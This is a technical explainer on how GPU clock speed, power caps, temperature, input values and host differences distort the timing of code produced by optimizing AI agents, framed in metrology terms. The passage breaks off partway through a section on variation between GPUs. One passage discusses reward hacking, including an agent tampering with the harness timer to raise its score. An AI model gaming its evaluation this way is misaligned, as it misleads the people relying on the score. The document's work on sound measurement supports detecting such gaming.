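# Controlling Physical and Environmental Conditions When Measuring the Performance of Optimizing AI Agents

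## What a performance score measures, and which conditions belong to it

An optimizing agent is an AI system that repeatedly changes a program or system and keeps the changes that raise a measured score, often speed. It starts from a working program, rewrites part of it, receives a measurement of the new version's speed, and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times. Developers use such agents to make software cheaper to run, and evaluators use the same loop to test how well an AI system does engineering work.

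A performance score depends on the machine as well as the code. A processor may slow down when it gets hot, other programs may compete for memory, and two processors of the same model rarely perform exactly alike. These effects are a nuisance to a person making one careful comparison, but they can raise the score of an agent that keeps whatever scores best, because a lucky measurement looks just like an improvement. Metrology, the science of measurement, has long dealt with conditions that shift a result. Its first step is to write down, before measuring, which quantity the number should represent.

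### From a submission to a speedup

Suppose an agent is working on a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). The kernel multiplies two large matrices, an operation that takes up much of the computing in neural networks. The agent submits its code to a harness, the software that runs, times and scores submissions. The harness compiles the code, runs it on test inputs and compares the output with that of a trusted implementation. It allows small differences because rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. Code that gives wrong answers gets no score, however fast it is.

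The next step is to time the multiplication. The host, meaning the particular machine with its processors, cooling, software and other users, has an ordinary processor (CPU) as well as the GPU. A program on the CPU places a launch request in a queue, then carries on with other work while the GPU works through the queue. If the harness reads the CPU's clock just before and just after the request, it measures only the time taken to place the request. To include the multiplication, it has to wait until the GPU has finished before reading the clock again. Alternatively, the harness can have the GPU record time stamps before and after the kernel, which removes most of the CPU's part from the interval.

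The harness usually starts with a few untimed warm-up runs to let caches, clock speeds and temperature settle. It then times many runs and reduces them to one number, such as the mean, median or minimum. The speedup is the baseline's runtime divided by the candidate's.

Suppose the baseline takes 2.40 milliseconds and the candidate 1.60, a speedup of 1.50. If the baseline's run warms the chip so that it runs 5 per cent slower for the candidate only, the candidate takes 1.68 milliseconds and the speedup drops to 1.43 with no change in the code. If the chip runs 5 per cent slower for both, the speedup stays at 1.50. A fixed delay changes the ratio even when it affects both runs equally. If launching adds 10 microseconds to every reading and the agent cuts a very short kernel from 20 microseconds to 10, the harness records 30 and 20 and computes a speedup of 1.5, although the kernel is twice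 as fast.

### The speed of the product and the success of the agent

A speedup describes what the agent produced, but many evaluations measure the agent itself, such as how much it can achieve with one GPU in eight hours. The score may then be the accuracy of a model the agent trained or the number of tasks it finished before time ran out, and neither requires timing anything at the end. Physical conditions still affect these scores because they change how much work the agent can do within the limit. If each experiment takes four minutes, the agent can run 120 of them in eight hours. On a hotter or busier host, where the same experiment takes five minutes, it can run 96. The final accuracy therefore depends partly on how hot or busy the host was, even if the evaluator computes it without error.

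The measured speed of a product depends on conditions during the timed runs, while success with given resources depends on conditions throughout the working period. For the second kind of score, the allowance of hardware and time is part of what the score means. An evaluation can also mix the two by giving an agent a fixed time to improve a kernel and reporting the final speedup as evidence of the agent's skill. Bad conditions on the host can then misdirect the agent's search and also distort the final timing.

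### Measurand, error and uncertainty

The standard terms come from the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM) and the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), both maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). According to the GUM (JCGM, 2008), every measurement begins with a specification of the measurand, the method and the procedure.

JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand*, from the vocabulary's third edition, defines the measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured". The word "intended" matters because the second edition's wording, "particular quantity subject to measurement", could equally mean whatever the instrument happened to be in contact with. An annotation that JCGM added in 2014 explains that the quantity being measured may differ from the one somebody wanted, and that distinguishing the two often makes it possible to calculate the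 wanted value from the measured one.

This distinction matters more for agents than for most laboratory instruments. Reward hacking means raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, so an evaluator can accuse an agent of it only if somebody has stated the intended quantity separately from the harness that estimates it. If the measurand is simply "the number the harness outputs", an agent that tampers with the timer has achieved a truly high value of it, and the score contains no error. Many benchmarks work this way by default, and there are respectable precedents for something close to it. JCGM (2023), a committee draft of the vocabulary's next edition, describes measurands that are defined by a documented procedure, such as the activity of an enzyme in blood plasma. Results for such a measurand are comparable only if they come from the same procedure.

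JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.16 measurement error* defines error as a "measured quantity value minus a reference quantity value". Someone checking a balance with a certified weight can calculate the error, but a new kernel has no certified runtime to subtract, so the error in its timing stays unknown. OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), the International Organization of Legal Metrology's reprint of the third edition, divides error into two components. Systematic error stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements, while random error varies unpredictably. A launch delay that adds ten microseconds to every reading is a systematic error. Repeating the measurement does not reduce it, but an evaluator who knows its size can subtract it. Brief interruptions by the operating system mostly produce random error, which averaging reduces.

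The error in a measurement is unknown, so JCGM treats a result as complete only if it includes a statement of its uncertainty. Measurement uncertainty is the spread of values attributed to the measurand, given the available information, and standard uncertainty is that spread expressed as a standard deviation. This spread is wider than the scatter of repeated runs because it also includes the uncertainty from imperfect corrections for systematic effects. For example, one hundred timings that agree to within a microsecond may all include the same ten-microsecond delay.

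Some of the uncertainty in a measurement comes from an incomplete definition of the quantity being measured. For example, "the runtime of this kernel on this model of GPU" does not specify clock speed or temperature. If the runtime ranges from 1.00 to 1.15 milliseconds depending on those conditions, every value in that range is a correct answer. JCGM calls this component definitional uncertainty and describes it as the practical minimum for any measurement of that quantity. Only a more detailed definition can reduce it, however good the timer is. An agent's claimed improvement of 3 per cent means little when the definition allows runtime to vary by 15 per cent.

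The remedy has a price, though. Every added detail makes the measurand sharper and ties the result more closely to one situation.

Reference conditions are stated values or ranges under which people agree to compare results, for instance a GPU temperature between 50 and 60 °C with no other users on the machine. JCGM's *[VIM3] 4.11 reference operating condition* uses the term in this sense and notes that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) uses "reference condition" for the condition in which an instrument's uncertainty is smallest. Evaluators should keep the two meanings apart, because a cool, idle machine may well give the steadiest timings but poorly represent the machines on which the kernel will later run.

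### The rod and the micrometer

Some conditions belong in the definition of the measurand, while others only disturb the reading. The vocabulary illustrates this well with the example of measuring a steel rod's length with a micrometer, a machinist's screw gauge.

Steel expands when it warms. A rod that is 100 millimetres long at 20 °C is about 0.0035 millimetres longer at 23 °C, enough to show on a fine micrometer. The warm rod really is longer, and no defect in the instrument is involved. If the measurand is the rod's length at 20 °C, the machinist must either bring the rod to 20 °C or correct the result:

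L₂₀ = L_T / (1 + α(T − 20 °C))

L_T is the length at the actual temperature T, and α is the expansion coefficient of the steel, roughly 11.5 millionths per degree. If the rod stays at 20 °C and the micrometer is warmed instead, the rod's length stays the same, but the expanded micrometer gives a slightly short reading. The micrometer's temperature is therefore an influence quantity in JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.52 influence quantity*, while the rod's is not, since it can be part of the definition of the measurand.

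When a GPU kernel is timed, the GPU is the thing being measured, and the CPU that launches and times the kernel acts like part of the measuring instrument. If the GPU gets hot enough to lower its own clock speed, the kernel really does take longer to run, so the description of what is being measured should include the GPU's temperature. If the CPU is in a power-saving state, it may take longer to send the request and to notice that the GPU has finished. That delay increases the measured time without changing how long the kernel takes to run.

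JCGM's *[VIM3] 4.22 variation due to an influence quantity* defines the term as the difference in indication when an influence quantity takes two values in succession while the measured quantity stays the same. One can measure this for a GPU kernel by holding the GPU's clock and temperature steady and timing the same code twice, first with the CPU in its power-saving state and then at full speed. If the GPU's own time stamps agree but the readings from the CPU's clock differ, the difference comes from the instrument.

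Correcting a kernel's running time for temperature is harder than correcting a steel rod's length, which can be done with a published coefficient. When temperature changes the clock speed, the effect on running time depends on how much of that time the kernel spends calculating rather than waiting for memory, and the agent may change that balance with every submission. An evaluator who timed kernels at the wrong temperature would, in effect, need a new coefficient for each candidate to correct the results.

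A computer component's role in this comparison depends on what is being measured. If the measurand is the time from a user's request to the answer, the CPU's launch work is part of that time, so the CPU's state affects the measurand itself, as the rod's state does. An influence quantity can also be located in the object being measured. In another of the vocabulary's examples, the concentration of bilirubin, a pigment, is an influence quantity when measuring haemoglobin in the same sample of blood plasma. The counterpart on a GPU would be work from an earlier launch that is still running when the timer starts. This work runs on the measured chip and can lengthen the reading even if the new kernel runs no slower once it begins.

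Measuring can also change what is being measured. JCGM gives the example of a battery whose voltage drops because the voltmeter draws current from it. Similarly, a harness that runs a kernel a thousand times in a row heats the GPU and fills its caches, which may give the wrong time if the goal is to measure a single call after a pause.

### Two meanings of "influence quantity"

The definition behind the rod example is narrower than the one in the GUM. The third edition of the vocabulary defines an influence quantity as one that, in a direct measurement, changes the relation between the reading and the result without changing the measured quantity. A speedup is an indirect measurement, a ratio of two runtimes, so under this definition one has to look for influence quantities in each timing.

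The GUM keeps the sense of the vocabulary's 1993 edition, which OIML's *influence quantity #00856* (2022) preserves. In this sense, an influence quantity is "not the measurand but that affects the result of the measurement". This includes the temperatures of both the micrometer and the rod, in direct and indirect measurements. The definition in Electropedia's *influence quantity* (2001), from the IEC's online dictionary, is intermediate. It again refers to the relation between indication and result, but its notes allow influence quantities to originate in the measured system, the measuring equipment or the environment.

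The difference between the two definitions matters in practice. Two engineers can agree on every fact about a test bench and still disagree on whether GPU temperature is an influence quantity, because one learned the term from the vocabulary and the other from the GUM. The broad sense is more useful when looking for problems on a test bench, since the first step is to list everything other than the measurand that can change the result. The narrow sense is useful afterwards, when choosing a remedy for each item on the list. The experimenter needs a better instrument or a correction if a condition changes only the reading, but has to decide what they want to know if it changes the true runtime.

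A fourth edition of the vocabulary is in preparation. At JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), in January, the committee decided to send its member organizations the final draft for a six-month vote. Only editorial comments could still change the text, and substantive ones would wait for a later edition. The copy in *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), from the Slovenian standards institute SIST, gives the voting period at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC as 21 April to 14 July 2026. In June, the catalogue page for ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2007) still listed the third edition as current and its replacement as under development.

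The new edition will probably not settle how to define influence quantities. The 2023 committee draft kept the narrow sense and the micrometer example but dropped the restriction to direct measurements, though the text that went to the vote may differ. The definition of measurement uncertainty was more contentious. According to JCGM, its two working groups could not agree on a proposal to define it as the doubt that remains about the measurand's value after a measurement. Of about 450 people who gave an opinion at a webinar in July 2025, two thirds favoured the change, but half also wanted more justification for it. The vocabulary's working group kept the old definition in its draft.

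The draft's changes matter little to evaluators, except that they should name the edition along with the term. In the draft's table of contents, "influence quantity" has moved from entry 2.52 to 2.16, "reference operating conditions" has moved from 4.11 to 4.22, and the entry on variation due to an influence quantity no longer appears.

### One kernel, three measurands

The question "How fast is this kernel?" has at least three reasonable meanings. The earlier matrix multiplication can illustrate them.

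| Measurand | Holds fixed | Averages over | Leaves out | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime at a fixed clock | GPU model, clock speeds, temperature range, inputs, absence of other users | Scatter between runs | The clock speed that the chip would choose under this kernel's load | Whether to keep a change to the code |
| Runtime in sustained production use | Host, cooling, power limit, pattern of requests | Changes in clock and temperature during the work | Cold starts, other hosts | Whether to deploy the kernel on this service |
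| Average runtime over a fleet | The set of hosts, the period, the weight of each host | Differences between chips, sites and neighbouring workloads | What any single host or user experiences | Whether a general rollout saves machine time |

**Runtime at a fixed clock** could be defined as the mean GPU time, after warm-up, that the kernel takes to multiply two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on one stated model of GPU, with its processor clock at 1,400 MHz, its memory clock at a stated value, a chip temperature of 50 to 60 °C, and nothing else running. This measurand is the closest to a laboratory quantity, and it suits checking whether an agent's last edit helped, which the agent must do at every step. However, it doesn't show the effect of electrical power on speed. One kernel may finish in fewer clock cycles than another by keeping more of the chip busy at once, but in ordinary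 use the extra power may force the clock down and cancel the gain. The choice of clock also slightly biases the comparison. Combining a slow processor clock with a full-speed memory clock makes memory faster relative to the processor, which favors kernels that spend much of their time accessing memory.

**Runtime in sustained production use** might be defined as the mean time per call over one hour of continuous service on a stated host, counted from when the temperature levels off. The test would use the manufacturer's default clock management, a stated power limit, cooling air at 25 to 27 °C, and the mix of matrix sizes that the service receives. Under this definition, the clock speed is part of the outcome because the kernel's power draw helps determine it, so locking the clock would remove part of what the evaluator wants to measure. The same is true of fixing the chip's temperature.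 The air temperature doesn't depend on the kernel, so the definition has to state it.

**Average runtime over a fleet.** A company with ten thousand GPUs may care little about any one of them, so its measurand could be the mean sustained runtime over all hosts in service during a given month, with each host weighted by its share of the calls. This quantity includes differences between machines, which the other two definitions exclude by naming a single chip model or host. The mean alone may not be enough, because when a phenomenon takes the form of a distribution, JCGM counts the whole set of quantities needed to describe it as measurands. For a fleet, that set might be the mean and the runtime that the slowest 5 per cent of hosts exceed. Measuring a fleet average requires runs on a sample of the fleet, since repeated runs on one host show only what OIML calls repeatability, the agreement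 between measurements made over a short time with the same system in the same place.

The three can disagree about which of two kernels is faster. In an invented example, kernel A takes 1.00 milliseconds at a fixed clock and kernel B takes 1.04. Under sustained load, A draws more power and the chip slows down, so A takes 1.15 and B takes 1.08. These sustained figures hold on the newer machines, which make up 80 per cent of the fleet. On the older 20 per cent, A takes 1.20 and B takes 1.60 because B relies on a larger cache. If every host handles the same number of calls, the fleet averages are 1.16 for A and 1.18 for B. A is therefore faster at the fixed clock and across the fleet, but B is faster under sustained load on a new machine, even though no timer was faulty. An agent rewarded on the fixed-clock figure would have chosen A, the slower kernel for someone running a single new machine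 under sustained load.

Reporting a speedup across a fleet also requires deciding whether to average the hosts' speedups or their runtimes. Suppose two hosts receive equal traffic, and a new kernel cuts the runtime from 2 milliseconds to 1 on one host but leaves it at 4 on the other. The average of the two speedups is 1.5, but the average runtime falls from 3 milliseconds to 2.5, which is a speedup of 1.2. Of the two figures, 1.2 measures how much machine time the new kernel saves the operator.

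## How clock speed, power and temperature change a runtime

A GPU's circuits work in step with a clock that ticks more than a billion times a second. A kernel that needs 2.7 million ticks takes 1.50 milliseconds at 1,800 MHz and 1.67 milliseconds at 1,620 MHz. A controller on the device keeps adjusting the frequency as power draw and temperature change. The runtime of unchanged code therefore depends on the cooling, what ran just before, and even the numbers in the input matrices. How much a change in frequency affects the runtime varies by kernel, from the full effect to almost none.

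### How a GPU sets its frequency

GPU makers advertise a base clock and a higher boost clock. NVIDIA's *GPU Boost* page, which covers its gaming cards, presents the base clock as a guaranteed minimum. In clock boosting, the card uses available power to raise its clock above that minimum until it reaches a preset power target. *Energy efficiency of a GPU-based computing system for High Energy Physics experiments* (2026) reports clocks typically 5 to 16 per cent above the advertised boost clock on GPUs processing particle-physics data.

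In outline, the controller repeats a short cycle:

1. It reads the power draw, the temperatures and the current clock.
2. If all of them are below their limits, it raises the voltage and the frequency together.
3. If the power draw exceeds the power cap, it lowers both until the draw fits. The manufacturer sets this cap in watts, and the machine's operator can usually lower it.
4. If the chip or its memory gets close to its maximum operating temperature, it lowers the clock even when the power draw is under the cap.

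Throttling means lowering the clock speed to limit either power or heat. *PACER* (Jain, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports that the controller on AMD's MI300X, a data-centre GPU rated at 750 watts, adjusts the clock every 1 to 2 milliseconds. Light work runs at a high clock because it never reaches the power cap, while dense arithmetic settles at a lower clock that keeps it within the cap.

Power throttling is normal on a healthy machine, while thermal throttling usually points to poor cooling. NVIDIA's *NvmlClocksEventReasons*, which documents the codes that explain a reduced clock, lists separate codes for the power cap and the software temperature limit. It also lists an emergency hardware slowdown, which at least halves the clock speed when the chip is too hot, the chip draws far too much power or the power supply signals a problem. AMD's *GPU violations* describes separate percentages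 for the time a GPU spends throttled by power and by temperature, and a GPU can show both at once.

The thermal limit can slow a GPU far more than the power cap can. In *Cloud GPU?*, the blogger matt recorded the state of a badly cooled H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, a hundred times a second during a training run. The clock held 1,755 MHz for about ten seconds and fell to 345 MHz within a minute. It then stayed mostly between 400 and 800 MHz, with the chip at about 88 °C. Training steps slowed from 0.7 seconds to 1.2–1.4 seconds. This was a single rented machine in poor condition, but an agent working for eight hours on such a host would complete about half as many experiments as on a properly cooled one.

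Some programs reach the power cap and others don't. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) measured the power draw of NVIDIA's B200 and B300 GPUs. A large vision transformer, a type of neural network dominated by matrix multiplication, drew 95 to 97 per cent of the rated power on both. Convolutional networks, an older design for processing images, drew only 36 to 53 per cent on the B300. Lowering the power cap slightly would slow the transformer but not the convolutional networks.

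The controller also takes time to respond to a change in load. Jain and colleagues found that kernels in machine-learning programs often last between a few hundred microseconds and a few milliseconds, so many finish before the controller has responded. A heavy kernel that follows a light one starts at the high clock set for the light one and briefly draws more than the rated power, until the controller lowers the clock. The same matrix multiplication can therefore behave differently depending on which kernel ran before it.

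The clock speed can change even within one matrix multiplication. The GPU splits the matrices into tiles and processes them in batches, and in one of Jain and colleagues' examples the last batch occupied only about half of the chip. Power draw dips when part of the chip is idle like this, and the controller then raises the clock speed.

Deliberately changing the clock frequency also takes time. *An in-depth study of GPU frequency-scaling latency and its optimization* found that switching took between 5.6 and 477 milliseconds on NVIDIA's GH200, depending partly on the initial and target frequencies. A harness that starts timing immediately after requesting a new frequency may record a few hundred short runs at the old one.

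### Why a little more speed costs a lot more power

Most of the power that a busy processor uses goes into switching its transistors. A standard approximation for this dynamic power is

P ≈ α · C · V² · f

The switching activity, α, is the fraction of the circuitry that charges and discharges in an average tick. A multiplier adds a lot to it when its input bits keep changing and almost nothing when idle. The capacitance, C, is the charge that the wires and transistors store per volt, and the chip's design fixes it. The voltage, V, is squared because a higher voltage puts more charge on each wire and also increases the energy needed for each unit of charge. The frequency, f, is the number of ticks per second, so doubling it doubles how often the chip uses this energy.

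A program affects α directly, through the circuits it uses and the data it sends through them. The controller can only change V and f, and it has to change them together because transistors switch faster at a higher voltage. A contributor to the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Achievable vs specification clock frequency* puts the usable range at about 0.7 to 1.05 volts. Below that range the transistors stop switching reliably, and above it they age early or fail.

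If the voltage rises in proportion to the frequency, dynamic power grows with the cube of the frequency. Lowering the clock speed by 10 per cent then cuts dynamic power by 27 per cent, since 0.9³ is about 0.73, while raising dynamic power by 20 per cent increases the clock speed by only about 6 per cent. This relationship no longer holds at the bottom of the voltage range, where the controller can lower only the frequency and power falls no faster than speed.

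The formula leaves out the power used by the memory chips and by leakage current, which flows through transistors even when they are not switching. These can make up much of the total power draw. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) cut the clock speed of an H200, an NVIDIA GPU with faster memory than the H100, to about a fifth while it generated text. Power draw fell only by a factor of about 1.5.

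Leakage also connects temperature with the power cap. It increases as the chip warms, leaving less power under the cap for computing. A warm chip can therefore run at a lower clock than a cool one even when both are well below the thermal limit.

### Bursts, cold starts and the order of runs

A chip that has been idle can briefly run faster than it can sustain. It is cool, so it leaks less current, and its heat sink can absorb heat for a while before the temperature rises. The power supply can also deliver more than its rated power for a short time. Jain and colleagues cite an industry specification that allows twice the rated power for up to 20 microseconds and 1.1 times the rated power for up to 20 milliseconds.

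The gain can be large. According to *Joule is FLOP* (2026), when a B200 goes from idle to full load, its power rises to about 1,100 watts for the first few hundred milliseconds. The forum contributor who described the voltage range reported that a graphics card with an advertised boost clock of 1,545 MHz reached about 1,920 MHz in short bursts.

Jain and colleagues tested how much short bursts of power affect speed during ordinary work. They built a mechanism that reacts within microseconds and used it to hold an MI300X to its 750-watt rating while a language model processed its prompt. The model took 26 per cent longer to produce its first word. Allowing peaks of 1.4 times the rating restored the original speed, and a limit of 1.2 to 1.3 times nearly did.

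Preliminary results in *Empirical Analysis of GPU Frequency Behavior Under ML Workloads* (Le, La and colleagues, 2026) show that laptop-class and thermally constrained NVIDIA GPUs set their clock speed for the next 20 milliseconds based on roughly the last 80 milliseconds of activity. As a result, adding up the runtimes of separately timed kernels can give the wrong total for a program that runs them one after another.

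A device can also run slowly until it has warmed up. Some of this is ordinary, because an idle GPU lowers its clock and needs time to raise it, and the first runs have to fill empty caches. In a stranger case, users of NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor, a small computer for robots, reported in the forum thread *GPU needs to be "warmed up" to achieve maximum performance* that its memory bandwidth stayed near 237 gigabytes per second for minutes under load and then jumped to about 261. Setting the clocks to their maximum didn't help.

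One user found that the jump in speed came when the GPU reached about 50 °C. Another kept the device at about 58 °C overnight by changing the fan settings, and in the morning it was fast from the first request, which makes caching an unlikely explanation. NVIDIA's staff reproduced the slow start. Participants suspected a power management fault, but the thread ends without an established cause.

Either effect can produce a measured speedup when the code is no faster. In an invented example, the baseline is the kernel from the start of this section, which needs 2.7 million ticks, and the candidate is an exact copy of it. The GPU starts from idle, runs at 1,800 MHz for 300 milliseconds and then settles at 1,620 MHz. The harness times 200 calls of each version, and the first 200 calls take exactly 300 milliseconds.

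| What the harness does | Baseline | Candidate | Apparent speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the candidate first, from idle | 1.67 ms | 1.50 ms | 1.11 |
| Times the baseline first, from idle | 1.50 ms | 1.67 ms | 0.90 |
| Makes 500 warm-up runs, then times both without a pause | 1.67 ms | 1.67 ms | 1.00 |
| Makes 500 warm-up runs, times the baseline, pauses to compile, then times the candidate | 1.67 ms | 1.50 ms | 1.11 |

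The last row is easy to produce by accident. Compiling a GPU kernel can take many seconds, and a harness that compiles between the two timings gives the chip time to cool. The candidate then benefits from a burst that the baseline missed because the warm-up had used it up. On a device like the Thor, the order bias would be reversed. If the harness timed the baseline before the jump and an identical candidate after it, a kernel limited by memory bandwidth would show a speedup of 261/237, or 1.10.

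Warm-up runs help only if they last long enough, which depends on the kernel's run time as well as the number of runs. *ThunderKittens 2.0* (Sul and Ré, February 2026), the release post for a toolkit for writing GPU kernels, recommends 500 warm-up runs so that the power draw settles. For the kernel in the table, 500 runs take about 0.8 seconds and outlast the burst, but for a kernel that takes 20 microseconds, they take only 10 milliseconds and end when the burst has hardly begun. Neither warm-up would have been long enough for the badly cooled H100, which slowed down after ten seconds, or for a Thor that needs minutes of warm-up. It is safer to monitor the clock speed and temperature and start timing when both stop changing.

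### How input values change speed

Standard dense kernels use the same number of operations to multiply two matrices of a given size whatever values the matrices contain, because they don't skip zeros or take shortcuts for round numbers. The runtime therefore doesn't depend on the values as long as the chip stays below its power limit.

The input values matter because they affect α, the switching activity. A wire uses energy when it changes between 0 and 1. If consecutive numbers passing through a multiplier have similar bits, few wires change and the chip draws less power. On a chip at its power cap, the controller can then raise the clock. Under the cube rule, inputs that lower the switching activity by 20 per cent let the clock rise by about 8 per cent at the same dynamic power.

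Gregersen, Patel and Choukse studied the first half of this chain, from input values to power, in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* (2024). They multiplied 2048 × 2048 matrices on an NVIDIA A100 with a 300-watt limit and varied only the contents. They tested 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers, 16-bit numbers on the GPU's dedicated matrix units, and 8-bit integers. Each result was the average of ten sets of random inputs, with 10,000 or 20,000 multiplications per set. They sampled power every 100 milliseconds and discarded the first half second as warm-up.

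Input patterns changed the power draw by up to 38 per cent. Making the values more alike lowered it, as did sorting them, replacing some with zeros or drawing them all from a small set. Spreading random values more widely around zero made no significant difference. However, adding zeros to matrices that were already sorted could raise the power draw, with a peak at 30 to 40 per cent zeros for floating-point numbers. Tests on three other NVIDIA GPUs, including the newer H100, showed similar trends, though they were weaker on the Quadro RTX 6000.

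Runtimes in the A100 experiments stayed the same to within about a microsecond because Gregersen and colleagues deliberately chose the largest power-of-two matrix size that didn't consistently throttle the GPU. The study therefore provides clean evidence about power but none about speed. They present bit flips as a hypothesis to explain the changes in power, and this explanation is less certain than the power measurements. Power tended to fall when the bits of the multiplied numbers matched more closely, but not in every experiment.

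*Power/Frequency characteristics of compute bound codes on A40, A100 and H100 GPU* (Ujeniya) presents measurements from November 2025 on matrices filled with random numbers, steadily increasing numbers or one repeated constant. On an A40, all three drew the full 300 watts, and the random matrices ran slowest, at the lowest clock speed. On an A100, where the clock stayed at 1,410 MHz, all three ran equally fast and differed only in power. An H100 with a 500-watt cap throttled, and the speeds differed again. Input values changed the speed only on the two GPUs that were throttling.

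Sul and Ré found this effect by accident while comparing their own matrix multiplication kernels with those in CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source kernel library. The CUTLASS kernels were consistently faster, by 100 to 150 TFLOPs (trillions of floating-point operations per second), when they ran in the library's own timing tool, the CUTLASS Profiler. The cause was the inputs, which the profiler rounds to the nearest integer by default before passing them to the kernel.

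Most of the bits in a floating-point number are zero when it holds a small integer. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, seven bits hold the fractional part of a number. For 3 these bits are 1000000, while for 2.718 they are 0101110. Rounding to integers therefore means that fewer bits flip, so the GPU draws less power and throttles less. The apparent advantage came from the profiler's inputs and isn't evidence about the quality of NVIDIA's code.

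Sul and Ré then varied the number of time stamps, the way of clearing the cache between runs, the programming language of the harness, and the random distribution and seed. In their experience, such choices together can shift a result by up to 10 per cent. They don't break that figure down by cause, but it is large enough that if two kernels are timed by different harnesses, a 5 per cent difference between them may be due entirely to the harnesses.

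*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for training language models on B300 GPUs, also reports that the time a matrix multiplication takes depends on the values in the matrices. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues separately found that power limits the clock speed during very large grouped multiplications, which handle many matrices of different sizes in one launch.

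Input values belong in the definition of the measurand, alongside matrix size and number format. Using identical inputs for the baseline and the candidate removes the most obvious bias, but it doesn't make the result representative, because matrices of ones or small integers may run faster than the data the kernel will handle in use.

### Kernels limited by arithmetic and kernels limited by memory

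Throttling the processor clock slows a compute-bound kernel, which spends most of its time calculating. It may barely slow a memory-bound kernel, which spends most of its time waiting for data, because memory has its own clock that often stays constant when the processor clock changes.

The number of operations a kernel performs per byte of memory traffic indicates whether it is likely to be compute-bound or memory-bound. An H200 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read at most 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so arithmetic and memory traffic would take equally long at about 206 operations per byte. Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers requires about 1,365 operations for each byte it has to move, which makes it clearly compute-bound. Adding two long lists of such numbers requires only one operation for every six bytes, so it is firmly memory-bound.

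Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, tested 16 H100s and 16 H200s, running each test 50 times per GPU at power caps from 200 to 700 watts. A large matrix multiplication used all the power the cap allowed, and its speed followed the processor clock. Above 500 watts, each additional 100 watts raised performance by only about 10 per cent.

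In the memory-bound test, which combines long lists of numbers element by element, the H100 kept its full memory bandwidth even when capped at 200 watts. The H200 did so only at caps above 300 watts, because its faster memory uses more power and leaves less for the processor. At the lowest caps, the H200's processor clock dropped as far as 345 MHz, too slow to keep the memory busy. The H200 also drew about 250 watts when capped at 200. A cap set in a configuration file therefore does not prove how much power the GPU drew.

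Running a language model involves both kinds of work. The model processes all the words of a prompt together in large, compute-bound multiplications. It then generates the answer one word at a time and reads its weights from memory for each word, so this stage is mostly memory-bound. Ma and colleagues profiled the two stages on an H200 under a 600-watt limit. The large multiplications ran at 1.5 to 1.6 GHz during prompt processing and at about 1.83 GHz during generation, while light kernels ran close to 1.98 GHz. The clock varied by a quarter or more on one GPU at the same power limit.

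In the memory-bound part of the tests, changing the power cap between 280 and 700 watts altered the writing speed by less than 3 per cent. The GPU drew less than 300 watts and spent much of its time idle between kernels, waiting for the CPU to launch the next one. At a lower clock speed each kernel took longer, but the extra time replaced time the GPU would have spent idle. But when models wrote many long answers at once, the GPU's power draw approached 700 watts, and a 280-watt cap cut the speed of some models by up to 44 per cent. An evaluator who tested only short answers would have wrongly concluded that the cap didn't matter.

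A slower clock leaves a speedup unchanged only if it slows the baseline and the candidate by the same factor, and an optimizing agent often changes whether memory or arithmetic limits the kernel. Suppose a baseline running at 1,800 MHz needs 0.70 milliseconds for arithmetic and 1.00 millisecond for memory traffic. If the two overlap perfectly, the kernel takes 1.00 millisecond and is memory-bound. The agent then rewrites it to read less data and recompute some values. At the same clock speed, the candidate needs 0.80 milliseconds for arithmetic and 0.60 for memory traffic, so it is compute-bound and takes 0.80 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.25.

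If the clock falls by 20 per cent, to 1,440 MHz, for both versions, the baseline's arithmetic takes 0.875 milliseconds. That is still less than its memory time, so its runtime stays at 1.00 millisecond. The candidate's arithmetic now also takes 1.00 millisecond, and the speedup disappears. Each timing is correct for the clock speed at which the harness made it, but the agent's change is worth making only on machines that can sustain the higher speed.

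## How the choice of machine changes a result

Two GPUs of the same model can settle at different clock speeds even when they run the same kernel under the same power cap. Moving an unchanged program to another host with the same specifications can therefore change its runtime by more than the improvement an agent is trying to demonstrate. Repeating the measurement on one host doesn't reveal the difference, because every repetition uses the same chip and cooling.

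### Why identical machines differ

*ClusterBench* (2026), which describes a tool for benchmarking whole clusters, explains that small manufacturing variations cause leakage current and the highest usable clock frequency to differ from chip to chip. Under the same power cap, a chip with more leakage therefore runs at a lower clock frequency.

Uneven cooling can add to the differences between GPUs. Some servers hold their GPUs in two rows, and one row may receive air that the other has already warmed. *Methodology for GPU Frequency Switching Latency Measurement* (2025) tested only the front row of an eight-GPU server to avoid thermal effects, yet the four A100s still differed in how long they took to change frequency. In a server that *Lit Silicon* (2025) describes, GPUs running the same training job differed by about 6 per cent in median clock speed, and the hotter ones ran slower. A server's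 position in the rack also matters because it affects how warm the incoming air is.

Software can differ too. Firmware helps control clocks and fans, so two hosts with different versions may respond differently to the same load. The driver often performs the last step of compilation, so updating it can change the machine instructions produced from the same kernel. On a host with two CPUs, each with its own memory, the operating system may put a program's data in the memory farther from the GPU, so every transfer takes a longer route.

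Other users' jobs compete for any resources the host shares. *GEM* (2026), a paper on spreading a language model across unequal GPUs, lists operating-system scheduling, virtualization and contention on the link between CPU and GPU among the causes of variation. The load from other users can change within seconds, unlike a chip's leakage, which stays much the same from day to day.

### How much GPUs of one model differ

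Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, measured over 90 per cent of the GPUs in five large US computing clusters and collected more than 18,800 hours of data. Their main test multiplied the same two matrices on every GPU. Each matrix had about 25,000 rows, large enough for the GPU's clock speed to settle during a single multiplication. A run consisted of 100 multiplications after a warm-up run, and no other job shared the server.

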